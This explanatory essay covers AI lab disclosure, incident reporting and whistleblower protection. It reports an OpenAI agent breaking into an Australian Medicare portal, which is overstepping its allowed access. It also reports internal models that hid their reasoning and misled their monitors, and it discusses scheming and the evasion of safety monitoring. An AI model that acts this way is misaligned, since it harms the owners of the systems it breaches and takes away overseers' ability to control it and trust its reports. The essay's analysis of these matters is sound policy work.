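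The White House called it a request, but OpenAI had just seen the government give Anthropic an order. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of its newest models, and Anthropic had disabled the models for everyone. An executive order that month invited developers to offer models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, but officials hadn't yet worked out the details. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, called the government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

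OpenAI had been open with the government, which used what it learned to take over part of the decision. That may have been justified, since officials know things about foreign hackers that OpenAI doesn't. But a lab that expects this to happen after every private briefing has a reason to give fewer of them. Written rules on what officials may do with an early warning would make labs less wary of giving one.

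### What scholars want labs to disclose

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, drew attention to models that a company uses but never sells. They expect the most advanced systems to do their first work inside the labs, where they might pursue hidden goals or let a small group gather power unnoticed. They make five recommendations:

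- Safety frameworks should cover internal deployment, with tests for *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend) before anyone uses a model.
- A written policy should settle who may use an advanced internal model and for what.
- An oversight board and a dedicated team should supervise internal deployment.
- Labs should tell selected people, including cleared staff and government agencies, what the model can do, how it performed in tests and what safeguards it has, before internal use begins.
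- Labs and governments should plan together for emergencies.

The fourth recommendation would close much of the gap in SB 53, because the government would hear before the model started work rather than up to three months later. Stix and colleagues based their proposals partly on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. They suggest that governments could offer better security and access to energy in return for the information, which would give labs a reason to share it even without a law.

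Charnock and colleagues set out what a lab should write down about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. For most questions, they recommend publishing a summary and giving the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted outsiders. The breakdown below gives examples from their proposal.

| Subject | What the public could read | What a regulator or trusted reviewer could also see |
|---|---|---|
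| Capabilities | Scores on a few standard tests, for each major update or every 90 days | How much computing goes to internal models |
| Usage | A general account, such as "coding and training data" | Which parts of the training process the model works on, and how long it runs without a person steering it |
| Safeguards | The types of monitoring in place | How well monitoring held up when testers tried to fool it |
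| Governance | Prohibited uses, and how staff report incidents | Detailed rules on who has access |

The last two entries in the right-hand column are inferences from their general approach. The computing figure is in the private column because publishing it could start a race. If a lab announced that it had shifted half its computers to automated research, its competitors might do the same. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a published description of safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them.

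They think most of these risks are manageable and that outside access is worthwhile. For example, a member of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Neither paper tests its proposals, though, and a disclosure table is harder to verify than to write. If a lab overlooks a capability in its own tests, it will leave that capability out of both columns of the table.

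Charnock and colleagues define an internal model more broadly than Stix and colleagues at Apollo, who mean a system available only to its developer. The broader definition also includes a model that customers can use, if it does sensitive work such as writing training code. This makes sense, since selling a model doesn't make it less able to sabotage research.

### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

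The Medicare case shows that the reporting laws do little for someone a model has harmed. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages released to the Australian parliament.

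| 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the email in a daily check |
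| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials had heard |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to send an email after recording the breach. It told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own.

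Waiting for the facts makes sense before publishing a scientific paper, but not before telling an organization that its system has been broken into. OpenAI could have sent an early message giving the date and the name of the portal, and saying it didn't yet know how much the agent had read. Services Australia could then have closed the security hole in August. The fear of spreading a hazard doesn't justify the delay either, because OpenAI could have described the method of entry only to the people able to fix the hole.

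If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 12 August, a notice would have been due by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit, 17 August under Europe's five-day limit for cyber breaches, and 27 August under California's SB 53. But New York's law wasn't in force, and the European rules might not have applied to an unreleased model attacking a computer in Australia. The event probably didn't count as an incident under SB 53, because nobody was killed or injured and OpenAI has described nothing that clearly matches the law's deception category. Even a prompt report would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Brussels, and none of these rules required anyone to tell Services Australia.

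OpenAI now says it will notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It told the inquiry it would welcome a mandatory reporting system. Such a system would need to specify who receives a report as well as when it is due, because the warning in this case sat in a public inbox for a day and a half and then took another week to reach the prime minister's office.

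### What the law protects an employee for saying

Someone at OpenAI knew about the breach for those 29 days. An employee who thinks leaders are wrong to keep quiet, or to continue with a dangerous model, first has to find out whom the law allows her to tell.

SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing or silencing a *covered employee* who speaks to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A reasonable belief protects her even if it turns out to be wrong. The danger doesn't have to involve a broken rule, which matters because a chief executive can follow every procedure and still misjudge a risk.

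However, the law defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models might not qualify, although an older California law protects employees generally when they report a violation to the government. The Assembly committee's list also shows that contractors were removed from the bill. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for any covered employee who believes in good faith that there is such a danger. They must send monthly updates on any investigation to the person who made the report.

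| | Who has protection | Whom they can tell | What they must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical incidents | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, applicants and others | The company, a public authority, and the public in some cases | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and shows a breach of EU law the directive covers |
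| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending US bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reasonable belief in a violation, a security weakness, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

The European protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. The protection covers more people than California's but mainly applies to reports of broken rules. An employee can go public if she has told the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. The American bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect someone who reports that a lab's poor security could let a foreign government steal its models, even if nothing has been stolen yet.

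None of these texts fits the case of the cheaper training method. A researcher who believes that publishing it would push every lab to hurry can't easily point to a specific danger, a breach or a security weakness. Her concern rests on a judgement about how competitors will behave, and her employer may disagree.

### The right to warn, and the companies' own channels

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks the employees feared were not yet regulated. The month before, Vox had revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, a practice OpenAI then dropped.

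The letter asked companies not to enforce such promises over concerns about risk, to support open criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Its boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an anonymous channel first once one existed.

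In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with rules for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, calls the rules partial because other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan at the time, and complaints about him went to Anthropic's president. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published no full policy at that point.

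Anthropic also promises not to impose agreements that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause can't cover safety concerns, and the person can reveal that it exists. This meets one of the letter's requests almost exactly. But the reporting channel is for suspected breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the chief executive followed the policy but made a terrible decision has no breach to report.

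AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that make internal reporting look risky. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had first reported internally, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If the 75% held for all whistleblowers, those who first reported internally would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who went straight to the SEC. But the two figures describe different groups, so the real ratio could be quite different. Part of the explanation is that a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. A lab that monitors its staff may find out about reports to outsiders too.

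### Proving a danger without spreading it

The researcher whose eleven lines of code more than doubled a model's score on a virus test might read answers that convince her the model isn't safe to develop, even though the chief executive has decided it still is. Her best evidence would be the answers themselves, which might help someone make a weapon. If she sent them to an official by ordinary email, they could reach someone who would use them that way.

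SB 53 protects an employee whose report is based on reasonable belief, so she doesn't have to send proof. She can describe the kind of task the model completed and give the date, the two scores, the storage location and the names of colleagues who saw the result. An investigator can then request the files or inspect them at the lab. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public-records requests, which makes even this description less likely to spread.

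The company might delete or alter the answers before anyone looks. She could guard against that with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different code, and for a long transcript nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. If she includes the hash in her report, an investigator can later confirm that the company has handed over the same file. The hash can't bring back a deleted file, but the company would find it awkward to explain why a file that several people remember is gone.

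Somebody still has to read and judge the answers, so the choice of recipient depends on what each one can check and how many new people will learn the secret. The ratings here are judgements.

| | Regulator | Cleared reviewer | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for the employee | Strong if the law names the office | Good for a federal testing body, weak for a private organisation | None under SB 53, conditional in the EU |
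| Ability to judge the danger | Often limited without expert help | High | Low |
| Ability to check by asking colleagues | Moderate, or high with legal powers | Low | High |
| Power to change the decision | Legal powers, often slow | Advice only | Public pressure, sometimes within days |
| Risk of spreading the hazard | Low to moderate | Low | High if given the details |

A regulator's lawyers may be unable to tell a real weapons recipe from a plausible mistake. A reviewer cleared to see hazardous material can do so by running the test on the lab's own computers and leaving with only an opinion. But a private reviewer usually depends on the lab for access, and an employee who approaches one without permission may be breaking her contract. It would be better for her to take a description to a regulator, who could then bring in the reviewer. Only one extra person would then need to see the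 answers.

She should never give a journalist the answers or the eleven lines. A newsroom can't evaluate them and would become a target for people who want them. A journalist can do more with facts about process, such as whether anyone outside the project reviewed the result and whether the directors heard about the dispute. Publishing these facts would do almost no harm, but SB 53 doesn't protect her for giving them to the press, even if every official she contacted has ignored her.

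### Two dozen sources

Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic went to the press anyway. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies feared their unreleased models were becoming too powerful to control. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Sources described tests in which the systems were difficult, and at times impossible, to control. Some staff wanted new training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Daily Sabah adds that they were debating whether future models should stay inside the companies permanently.

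The other outlets' articles all summarise the same Axios report. More than two dozen people is a lot for a news story, so the concern is hard to dismiss as one employee's grievance. But they are a small fraction of two companies that employ thousands, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. If colleagues have read the same alarming test report, their agreement is also not independent evidence of the danger. The story is good evidence of a serious dispute inside the labs, but much weaker evidence about which side is right.

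The sources seem to have managed the hazard fairly well. The published claims concern how models behave and what staff think of their leaders, and they contain no method that a rival or an attacker could copy. The claims drew attention within hours. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. If Congress invites them to testify, they will face the same problem as the researcher with her virus test, because the most persuasive details may be ones they shouldn't repeat in an open hearing.

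Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI's reply addresses only part of the complaint, since slowing a release doesn't affect a model that staff already use internally.
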